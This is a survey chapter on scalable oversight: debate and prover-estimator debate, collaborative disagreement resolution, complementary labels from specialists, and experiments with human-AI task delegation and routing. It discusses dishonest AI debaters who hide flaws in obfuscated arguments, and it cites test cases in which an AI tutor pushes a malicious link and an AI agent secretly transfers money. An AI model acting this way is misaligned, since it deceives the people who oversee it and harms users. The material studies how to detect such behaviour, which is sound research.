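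In the drug report, Alice might argue that the drug should be allowed into trials, while Bob argues that it should not. Bob disputes the claim that the drug is safe for the heart. Alice cites the animal study, in which the compound added only 6 milliseconds to the heart's recharging time, and Bob replies that those animals received a laboratory batch without the factory product's impurity. If Alice denies that the factory product contains an impurity, Bob quotes the measurement, and a chemist can settle the matter by reading one line. If Alice admits the impurity but says it is harmless, the debate continues until it reaches a claim about the heart that a cardiologist can judge.

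| | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the question | The coordinator and specialists, or a model that imitates them | The two AI systems |
| Who answers the parts | Separate copies of X, with no stake in the final verdict | The debaters, who each defend their own verdict |
| What the coordinator sees | The main question and a few short answers | One line of argument |
| What the cardiologist sees | Questions about the heart that need splitting | A claim about the heart, if the dispute ends there |
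| When the impurity comes to light | When somebody asks what it does to the heart | When Bob knows about it and raises it |

The last row shows debate's main appeal for partial experts. A coordinator who splits the report by subject may never think to ask about a danger that falls between subjects. Bob gains by finding that danger and isn't limited to a list of sub-tasks when looking for it, but this helps only if Bob is able to find it.

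### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious weakness in debate, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which they had found in experiments where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could break a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which had to be wrong, and the honest debater could not tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses very large numbers to illustrate the problem. A standard test can quickly show that a number is not prime, but if the number is the product of two huge primes, no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that such a number *is* prime. She divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that Alice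 is wrong about some range, but he would have to find a factor to say which one. He has to guess, and will almost certainly guess wrong.

An honest Alice can be in the same position from the judge's point of view. Suppose the judge thinks a hundred-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw. Bob picks a step at random, and it is correct. This would happen every time with a sound argument and 99% of the time with a flawed one, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 50.3%. To be 95% confident, the judge would need to see 95 of the steps checked and found correct, so the debate would save almost no checking.

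The problem affects amplification too, because H may split a question into subquestions that X cannot answer. It also limits how far the drug reviewers can rely on an AI critic. If the critic flags the dose calculation as wrong but cannot locate the error, the statistician still has to read the whole calculation.

One response is to forbid arguments that are too long to write out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side can always win with a reasonable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. These protocols require the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For computer code, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The judge still reads only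 a little, but the debaters can no longer go into detail only where they disagree.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the branching argument but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the *prover*, who divides claims into parts, and Bob is the *estimator*, who only says how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Alice earns more if Bob's probability favours her answer.
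2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts. If they imply a different probability for the whole from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses if she predicted the opposite.
4. Alice chooses one part, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
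5. At the bottom, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities, and Alice again gains or loses according to how far off Bob was and in which direction.

Suppose Bob gives the claim about the heart a 60% chance of being true and Alice says this is too low. If Bob's probabilities for the parts then imply 80%, Alice gains 0.2 times that round's weight. Later rounds have more weight, so if Alice is honest and eventually catches Bob in an error, she can recover what she lost earlier.

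Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a hundred steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. She divides them into ten groups of ten. Bob gives the conclusion almost no chance of being true but gives each group a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a group and divides it into its steps, and Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. The human checks one step and finds it correct. Bob's estimate was off by one percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

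A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a *sound* argument of a hundred steps. Bob would say that one step must be wrong and give each of them 99%, and an honest Alice would also earn next to nothing. The protocol therefore guarantees a worthwhile reward for honesty only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related to one another. The division is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

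P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies do. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If exactly ten of them, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong. No smaller chance of error per study would always remove the majority, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4.

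For a sound argument whose hundred steps must all be right, ρ is 100. If exactly one step is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be that step, then each has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. When ten lines of evidence all agree and the majority decides the conclusion, ρ is only 2. To deny that conclusion outright, Bob would have to give at least one line a 50% chance or less of being right. Alice could choose that line and win half a point, compared with a hundredth of a point in the hundred-step argument.

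The main theorem sets two bounds on Alice's reward in a debate with d levels of division. If an honest Alice can answer every part correctly and her division is stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some version of Bob can limit her average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. That Bob needs more computation than Alice, but not vastly more. Together, these bounds mean Alice does best by answering truthfully.

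Only the first guarantee depends on stability. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true conclusion, the protocol rejects it, but it still doesn't reward false conclusions. For a safety check, rejecting a true conclusion is better than accepting a false one. But part of the original problem remains unsolved, because the protocol can't distinguish a long, fragile argument that is correct from one that is incorrect, so it rejects both.

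How well the protocol works depends on the form of the argument. In the drug report, the rule "approve if the chemistry, the heart data and the statistics are all sound" has three parts and a ρ of 3, which makes it as fragile as a three-part rule can be. A finding of heart safety that rests on ten agreeing studies would suit the protocol much better. If an argument has three levels, with ten parts at each, a Bob who challenged parts at random might need about a thousand debates to hit a single flaw. When ρ is 2, a useful training signal appears after roughly 2³, or eight, debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof assistant such as Lean for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

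There are several reasons for caution. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, and the revision of July 2026 corrects it by defining stability in terms of each part's overall probability instead of its probability given the other parts. In the proof, the computation Bob may need grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each division. This factor is 512 for three parts but more than a billion for ten. The proof also builds Bob by a procedure nobody could run, because each step requires knowing the true answers. It therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will produce one. Finally, the guarantees concern average rewards rather than any particular verdict, and they assume that the human judgments at the lowest level are right, so a systematic mistake by the chemists would go uncorrected.

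### Resolving disagreements together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which two AI advisers who disagree cooperate rather than compete. They look for the *crux*, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either adviser may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

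The researchers took 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them correct. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges.

| What the judge had to go on | Judge's accuracy with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers | Judge's accuracy with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as advisers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
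| Separate arguments from both advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| A debate between them | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |

Averaged over both pairs, accuracy was 62.1% with collaboration and 49.2% with debate. Debate did no better than a coin toss between the two answers. But anyone who knew which adviser was stronger could have reached 64.6%, slightly more than collaboration, by always taking that adviser's first answer. With the first pair, the judges also did better when the advisers never spoke to each other.

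These debates are a weak test of the original proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted to train debaters against each other until lying no longer helped them win, whereas Jiang and colleagues gave untrained debaters instructions and a fixed side to defend. The judge's ability also mattered. When the researchers repeated the comparison with stronger judges, debate did about three percentage points better than the alternative.

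Collaboration also leaves the judge little to do. In the researchers' count for GPT-4o-mini, the judge accepted the advisers' joint answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they reached one, so it would rarely have rejected a mistake they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and note that a dishonest adviser could defeat either method. This is a large assumption for oversight, which has to work when a system is unreliable.

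The crux of a disagreement may be more useful to partial experts than agreement between the advisers. If two AI advisers could narrow a dispute about the drug to whether one impurity slows the heart's recharging, the coordinator would know to ask a cardiologist and what to ask. The experiment provides little evidence of how well that would work, because only 12 of the 619 discussions counted ended with the advisers still disagreeing, and the judges were models with no specialism.

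## Using specialists who can only rule answers out

Amplification and debate break a hard question into easier ones. Yin and colleagues instead keep the question whole and divide its possible answers among specialists. Suppose an AI system must decide whether a patient has a heart disease, a cancer, a nervous disorder or a digestive disease. The cardiologist can say only whether it is the heart disease, the oncologist only whether it is the cancer, and so on. When a specialist rules out an answer without knowing the right one, that judgment is called a *complementary label*, whereas an *ordinary label* states the right answer.

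### From rejections to an accuracy estimate

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For each question, a coordinator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is theirs. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary label, which only rules out that specialist's answer. The AI answers the same questions, and the coordinator compares its answers with the labels.

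The coordinator picks at random, so each of the K − 1 wrong answers is equally likely to be the one ruled out. This would not hold if specialists chose what to reject, since they would probably choose the most obviously wrong answers.

Let A be the AI's accuracy, and let q be the share of items on which it avoids the ruled-out answer. When the AI is right, it always avoids that answer. When it is wrong, it has given one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). So

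q = A + (1 − A)(1 − 1/(K − 1)) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers and a true accuracy of 0.8, q, the share of items on which the AI's answer isn't ruled out, is 2.8/3, or about 0.933. Treating q as the accuracy would overrate the AI by 13 percentage points, but the formula gives 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 0.8. The AI gives a ruled-out answer on 6.7% of items, and only a third of its mistakes are ruled out, so it must be wrong on 20%. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) gives a more general version of the formula and suggests using it to choose between models when nobody has the true answers.

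Complementary labels are less informative than ordinary ones, because the formula multiplies any chance error in q by K − 1. Matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes

(1 + (K − 2)/A) × n

complementary labels. In the example that is 3.5 times as many. With ten possible answers and the same accuracy it is 11 times as many, and with sixteen answers and an accuracy of 0.2 it is 71 times.

The random choice also picks the right specialist one time in K. With four possible answers, 1,000 queries should produce 250 ordinary labels and 750 complementary ones. The 750 are worth about 214 ordinary labels, so the 1,000 queries are worth about 464. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to whichever estimate varies less.

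If the only aim is to score one AI system, the coordinator can use fewer queries by asking the specialist responsible for the answer the AI gave. The specialist's "yes" or "no" shows whether the AI was right, so 1,000 queries are as informative as 1,000 ordinary labels and need no formula. Choosing specialists at random produces labels that do not depend on any system's answers, so the same set can also score a second system, or hundreds of versions of the first.

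The coordinator could also keep asking specialists about one case until somebody says "yes". With four possible answers, three rejections also settle the case, so this takes 2.25 queries on average, and 1,000 queries would give about 444 right answers. The panel can therefore answer every question the protocol covers, even though no single member can. Random querying is useful because only one specialist has to study each case.

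### Tests with simulated specialists

In all of the paper's experiments, a program made the labels from a benchmark's answer key, without any specialists. The tests therefore show that the formula works when its assumptions hold and how large the chance errors are, but not how reliably a cardiologist rules out heart disease.

Yin and colleagues first used four standard multiple-choice tests, with small OpenAI models as the AI. They took 300 labels of each kind, but only 120 of each for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The figures are averages over three runs, and the number after ± is the typical chance error of a single run, in percentage points.

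| Test | Possible answers | Accuracy on the full answer key | Estimate from ordinary labels | Estimate from as many complementary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 |
| MedQA (US medical licensing) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 |

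The complementary estimates are close on average, but a single estimate could easily be off by ten points on three of the four tests. Complementary labels are more useful as a supplement to ordinary ones. On MMLU-Pro, adding nine for every ordinary label cut the typical error from 2.4 points to 1.8.

The finance test used company filings from *EDINET-Bench* (2025), a Japanese benchmark, and asked the AI which of sixteen industries each company belonged to. A sector analyst could plausibly rule out one industry. The AI was right only about a fifth of the time, and complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong, are weakest when accuracy is that low. On the original 496 reports, complementary labels alone gave an accuracy estimate of 11%, with a typical error of 16 percentage points. Extending the set to 3,269 reports reduced the error to about 6 points.

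For the medical test, the AI sorted research abstracts into five groups of conditions. It was right about 70% of the time by either kind of label, with typical errors of around one point. The groups match medical specialties only roughly. According to the counts in *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification* (2022), a third of the abstracts fall under "general pathological conditions", which is not a specialty. The abstracts are also not patient cases. One in *medical abstracts*, an online copy of the set, is about tissue around loose artificial joints in dogs. Yin and colleagues say they know of no public medical benchmark in which each answer belongs to one specialty.

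### Improving an agent with rejections

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve AI agents. They used two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, which generate many ways of organising a language model's work, score each on practice questions and build on the best. The score is normally accuracy against the right answers, but Yin and colleagues calculated it from complementary labels, either as q itself or as the corrected estimate. On GPQA, the mathematics problems and the medical abstracts, the resulting agents did better on new questions than hand-designed agents. The best medical agent from ADAS first listed the main medical principles in an abstract, then used the list to classify the abstract.

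This result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The baselines were hand-made designs, so some of the gain may come from trying many designs rather than from the labels. The scores were also noisy. For an agent that was right 45% of the time, the corrected accuracy would have a typical error of 12 percentage points if each of the 88 GPQA practice questions supplied one complementary label, compared with 5 for ordinary labels.

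The choice of score made a surprising difference. On GPQA, the agent from ADAS reached 47.2% when q guided the search and 42.4% when the corrected estimate did. On the medical abstracts, the corrected estimate did better, at 67.8% to 61.6%. Yin and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the corrected estimate's larger variance. But the correction only stretches the scale, so it enlarges real differences between agents as much as the noise and ranks any set of agents in the same order as q. The gaps more likely reflect luck in the search, or the way the programs use the size of a score. The main comparison reports whichever score did better, so it probably overstates the method's performance a little.

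### When specialists reject the right answer

The formula assumes that specialists never rule out the true answer. Suppose instead that 5% of their rejections do rule it out, independently of whether the AI is right. On those items, the AI avoids the ruled-out answer only when it is wrong, which is 20% of the time. In the example, q becomes 0.95 × 0.933 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.897, and the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.69. Collecting more labels would not correct this error, because the estimate would converge to 0.69.

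With four answers and this error rate, the estimate is 0.8A + 0.05. An AI with a true accuracy of 0.9 would score 0.77, so the better system still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. This kind of error therefore distorts comparisons between systems much less than it distorts the accuracy figures.

The estimate can also be too high. If the same 5% of wrong rejections all fall on cases that the AI gets wrong too, the estimate rises to 0.85, because the AI gets credit for avoiding an answer that was right. This could happen if unusual cases mislead the specialist and the AI in the same way.

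Error rates of this size are realistic. For *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to pick one wrong label from four for everyday pictures. Between 2.8% and 5.2% of the labels they picked were right, depending on the set of pictures. The workers also picked some labels, such as "airplane" and "automobile", more often than others. Asking about one random answer removes this bias, but not the mistakes. When Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on one of these sets, the best reached 38% accuracy, compared with 64% using simulated labels, and the workers' mistakes explained most of the gap. Training a classifier is not the same as estimating accuracy, but the result is a good reason to distrust tests that use only simulated labels.

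Specialists answer harder questions than crowd workers do. If specialists fail to recognise about 16% of the cases in their own field, 5% of their rejections are wrong when there are four possible answers. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* gives miss rates in medicine from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses. These rates are not limited to specialists. If all four panel members missed cases at the lower rate, the estimate in the example would be 0.78, and at the higher rate it would be 0.42.

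The coordinator can sometimes detect errors without knowing the right answers. If every question has exactly one right answer on the list, a randomly chosen specialist should say "yes" a quarter of the time. Specialists who miss 16% of their own cases will say "yes" only 21% of the time, and 1,000 queries are usually enough to detect the difference. But wrong "yes" answers on other cases can hide the shortfall. Identifying which labels are wrong requires more information. *CAVA* (2026), a method for judging the value of individual complementary labels, relies on a small set of items with known true answers.

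### Answers that belong to nobody

The right answer also has to be on the list. If it isn't, all four specialists can truthfully say "no", and whatever the AI picks is wrong. But it will still avoid the ruled-out answer three times in four, so the formula gives an accuracy of 25% instead of zero.

Each answer must also fall within exactly one specialism. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes IgG4-related disease, a rare inflammatory condition whose symptoms resemble those of cancers and autoimmune disorders. Patients often see several specialists, and many have unnecessary surgery or treatment before anyone identifies it. A panel might have no member who would claim this disease as part of their specialism, or two who would. Asking all the specialists about the same case would expose either problem, because none of them or more than one would say "yes". The protocol asks only one specialist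 per case, so a single case can't reveal the problem.

The drug report does not fit the protocol as it stands. "May the drug enter human trials?" has two possible answers, so ruling out one would settle the question, and none of the three checkers can do that. The coordinator could ask instead whether the report's flaw lies in the chemistry, the heart data, the statistics or nowhere. The chemist could then rule out the chemistry. But no checker specialises in the answer "nowhere", a report may have two flaws, and the impurity that affects the heart is in neither the chemist's field nor the cardiologist's. Yin and colleagues suggest a similar use in software, where engineers each say whether a bug comes from their component. The same problem would arise with a bug that appears only when two sound components interact.

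Even when all the assumptions hold, the method measures average accuracy on questions like those in the sample, not whether any single answer is correct. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a specialist rules out some answer other than the AI's, the chance that the AI is right rises only to about 86% (0.8/0.933). A hospital could use the method to decide which of two diagnostic systems to buy, but a doctor could not rely on it to decide how to treat a patient.

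### A group whose members never talk

In terms of the candidate conditions, the protocol supplies a shared task, because every specialist judges a case against the same list of answers. It also gives each specialist a sub-task they should be able to do. Like List's distributed premise-based procedure, it counts specialists' judgments only on their own subject. The list of who covers which answer serves as a directory, and the formula recombines their judgments, so no coordinator has to understand medicine.

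Because the specialists never communicate or adjust to one another, nobody can defer to a confident colleague, and the panel can be large and scattered. But each specialist reads a whole case and reports only "yes" or "no". A neurologist who rules out a nervous disorder may have noticed a sign that would interest the oncologist but has no way to report it.

The protocol also provides no outcome feedback, so it will not alert specialists who keep rejecting cases in their own field. The coordinator could test for this by adding some cases with known answers. There is also little experience of real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using in production any protocol proposed for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

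## What experiments with divided human checking have found

Yin and colleagues only simulated their specialists. Other researchers have had real people check parts of a question, though nearly all the checkers were laypeople recruited online. Some of these experiments split an argument into steps or a question into sub-tasks, while others assign some whole questions to people and others to an AI system.

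### One step of an argument at a time

In 2020 Ought tested the factored cognition hypothesis on arguments about film reviews. One person read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. That person then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using short quotations from the review. In the longer arguments, quotations supported several subclaims, which together supported the main claim. A second person who had read the review added quotations that counted against the argument.

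Each judge saw only one step. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, while others estimated how likely one subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it. Several judges rated each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
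| One level of argument | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Two levels of argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the judges learned almost nothing from the claim alone. The arguments helped, but the results do not show whether two levels are better than one. Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates separately for each row, after seeing the results, which probably overstates the accuracy in all three rows. Under another rule that Ought reports, accuracy was only 55%.

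The judges caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones, partly because of the rule for combining their judgments. With two levels, a step failed roughly whenever its most sceptical judge thought it less than 23% likely. Judges disagreed widely, and each argument received about 32 judgments, so a sound argument had many chances to fail.

Ought looked for other causes by examining 12 true claims that the judges had rejected under a slightly different rule. Mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to eight of the rejections. In six cases the evidence was too indirect to fit into a few quotations. For example, one review has a paragraph about a woman who meets a racist, a driver blowing smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph is favorable to the film only when read as a whole.

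The same lack of context let some false claims through. One was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations that included the words "kids" and "brats". The review made clear that the characters were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered, and the person arguing against the claim could use only short quotations. In eight of the nine false claims that passed under this rule, judges did not notice that important evidence was missing. Ought expected larger arguments and written rebuttals to help, but did not test either in this experiment.

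### Sub-tasks chosen by an AI system

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had an AI system divide questions into sub-tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources and tested this method, which they call subtask delegation, on 191 of those where the system, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. The system split each question into about nine sub-tasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the sub-tasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could correct its answers to the others. The system then combined the sub-task answers into a final answer.

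The researchers used some of the 191 questions to set up their methods and reported results for the other 122. In the table, "people alone" means the majority answer of three people who worked separately on the whole question.

| Kind of question | Number | People alone | AI alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Reading comprehension on long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
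| Extremely hard academic questions | 11 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously | 17 | 52.9% | 82.4% | 0.0% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 37.7% | 29.5% |

The web-search questions are the best evidence for dividing the work. Many require several separate facts, such as who joined a council in the year of some other event. People could look up each fact by itself, and they handled nearly half of the sub-tasks. Delegation did better than either people or the AI system alone, though its ten-point gain over people alone was only two questions out of twenty.

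The 25-point gain in reading comprehension is weaker evidence, because people had to answer only 0.5% of those sub-tasks and the AI system handled the rest. Delegation produced exactly the same score as the AI system alone.

On the science questions, the AI system sometimes answered every sub-task confidently and wrongly, so nothing prompted a person to step in. The people were also not scientists. (The right answer was always the first option in this set, and people chose the first option more often than in other sets, so the 50% for people alone may be too high.)

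Xu and colleagues' detailed results show that delegation reduced accuracy on deception to zero in all three sets of conversations, although their introduction describes this as no gain. They suggest that the AI system split up the topic of each conversation and dropped the question it was supposed to answer about the conversation. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening, and the system produced ten sub-tasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The system produced fourteen sub-tasks about spreadsheet columns and payments, none about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, and answered them all itself.

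A score of zero on a yes-or-no question is worse than guessing. About a third of the conversations in the full collection were honest, so always answering "not suspicious" should have been right for some of the 17 test conversations, unless all of them were deceptive. Perhaps many of the final answers did not address the question. In that case, the people who filled in the gardening sub-tasks may have done them well, but they were no longer contributing to the shared task.

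### Keeping the question in view

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) changed the procedure to avoid this problem. Their AI system, a Gemini model from Google, stated the overall goal and explained how each sub-task served it. They tested the new procedure with 416 raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions covered whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and matters of fact, reasoning and bias.

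The collapse on deception did not recur. On held-out questions about deceptive messages, people with delegation were right 48.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for people without help. (The two experiments used different models and mostly different questions, so the clearer instructions may not be the only reason.)

Over all the questions, the majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with delegation. Nearly half of this small gain came from the 120 questions about bias and fairness, which make up only 3% of the set. Accuracy on those questions rose by more than 30 points.

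On the questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The reported figures imply that Gemini was right about 63.4% of the time by itself, so the results for every 1,000 questions look like this:

| | Questions | People right without help | People right with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini right | 634 | 493 | 565 |
| Gemini wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

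With delegation, people got 72 more questions right where Gemini was already right and 52 fewer where it was wrong. Their overall score was therefore slightly higher, which would matter most if their answers replaced Gemini's. But oversight is meant to find the AI system's mistakes, and a rater who copied all of Gemini's answers would find none while scoring 63.4%, more than the unassisted people.

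If a developer trains a system by rewarding answers that people approve, people who repeat the system's mistakes will teach it to keep making them. For example, people checking detailed but unsafe household plans judged correctly 89.7% of the time without help and 84.9% with delegation, although they got better at recognising safe plans.

Delegation also made the people's judgments less useful as a second opinion. Without help, their errors had a correlation of 0.41 with Gemini's, and the figures above imply that delegation raised it to about 0.68. By the formula for the effective number of judgments, this reduced the combined worth of Gemini and the people from about 1.4 independent judges to about 1.2. Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Claude Sonnet, an AI model from another company, so on this measure Claude Sonnet would have provided a more independent check than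 people who worked through Gemini's sub-tasks.

One likely reason is that people had little to do except review Gemini's answers. On the largest dataset, which covered cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the sub-tasks. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, individual people's accuracy on questions the AI system got wrong was almost the same with delegation (20.5%) as without help (19.3%).

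These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate online studies, and their records do not show that people were randomly assigned to receive help. The people in one study may have been more careful or more knowledgeable than those in the other. Only 11 people judged the household plans without assistance, compared with 43 who had delegation. The researchers also sorted the questions by whether Gemini's separate answer to the whole question was right, but that answer did not always match the advice people saw.

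Small differences in data handling could also produce misleading results. At first, the program that read the answers to the cultural questions discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers given with delegation. Correcting this removed most of delegation's apparent advantage on that dataset. The fall from 36.2% to 21.8% is too large to be a rounding error, but it needs confirmation from an experiment that randomly assigns people to conditions.

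### Help that leaves the judgment to people

What an AI system shows people may matter more than how much it helps them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. They built an AI fact-checker that divided a sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. For 280 sentences on which it was unsure, they showed different groups of people different parts of its work.

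Individual people working without help were right about 69% of the time on these sentences, and the fact-checker about 60%. People who saw only its search results and chosen quotations were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only kind of help that produced a clear overall improvement:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
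| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower than with no help |

People could check the quotations for themselves. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people most when the fact-checker was right, but was among the most harmful options when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. The study also included a simple debate, in which people saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". The debate neither misled nor helped them.

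*Confirmation bias* (2025), by Recchia and colleagues, reports two studies in which people checked answers from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. None of the simple oversight methods tested gave an overall advantage. In one study, showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the system was wrong. In the other, people became more confident in the system's answer after researching it online, even when the answer was wrong.

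Access to outside evidence is therefore not always enough. A person who starts from the AI system's answer may look for reasons to accept it, much as members of a hidden-profile group discount evidence against their initial preference. Jain and colleagues' most useful form of help avoided this starting point by not showing a verdict. For the drug report, this suggests giving the cardiologist the heart tracings and relevant studies first, and showing the AI system's conclusion only after the cardiologist has reached their own.

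Jain and colleagues also found that the best kind of help can change. In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's complete work, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered people's accuracy.

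### Choosing which questions go to people

Even if people find some of an AI system's mistakes, someone still has to decide when to use the people's answers. The usual method is to use the AI system's answer when the system is confident and the people's answer otherwise. In the table, "perfect routing" means always choosing a right answer when either source has one. The figures for people are for their majority answers without AI help, and the "routing" column gives the best result each team reports using those answers.

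| Experiment | AI alone | People alone | Routing | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini | 64.9% | 64.6% | 65.7% | 78.1% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

(The figures for the last two experiments cover only questions that the researchers had set aside for testing.)

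Routing worked for Jain and colleagues because people were more accurate than the fact-checker where its confidence was low. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the majority answer of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using the people's answers for those sentences gave about 30 more correct verdicts. When people also saw search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% limit using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences, although other limits also improved accuracy.

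In Xu and colleagues' study, people did no better than the AI system on the questions where the system was least confident. People got 35.2% right and the system got 37.7%. People did know some answers that the system got wrong, but the system was confident on most of those questions. Routing sent people only nine of the 85 test questions that they alone got right. On the questions about deception, the system's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

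Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing scored 0.3 points below the better single source on average. One rule for Gemini always kept Gemini's answer and so missed all 418 test questions that only the people got right.

A weak signal for choosing between people and Gemini recovers little accuracy because its wrong choices cancel most of the gains from its right ones. People working without help were right where Gemini was wrong on 13.2% of the questions, and Gemini was right where they were wrong on 14.2%. The choice affects accuracy only on these questions. If a routing rule sends 60% of the first group to people, but also 40% of the second, it gains 0.6 × 13.2, or 7.9 points, over leaving everything to Gemini, and loses 0.4 × 14.2,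 or 5.7 points. The net gain is 2.2 points out of a possible 13.2. A rule that sends half of each group to people does slightly worse than leaving everything to Gemini.

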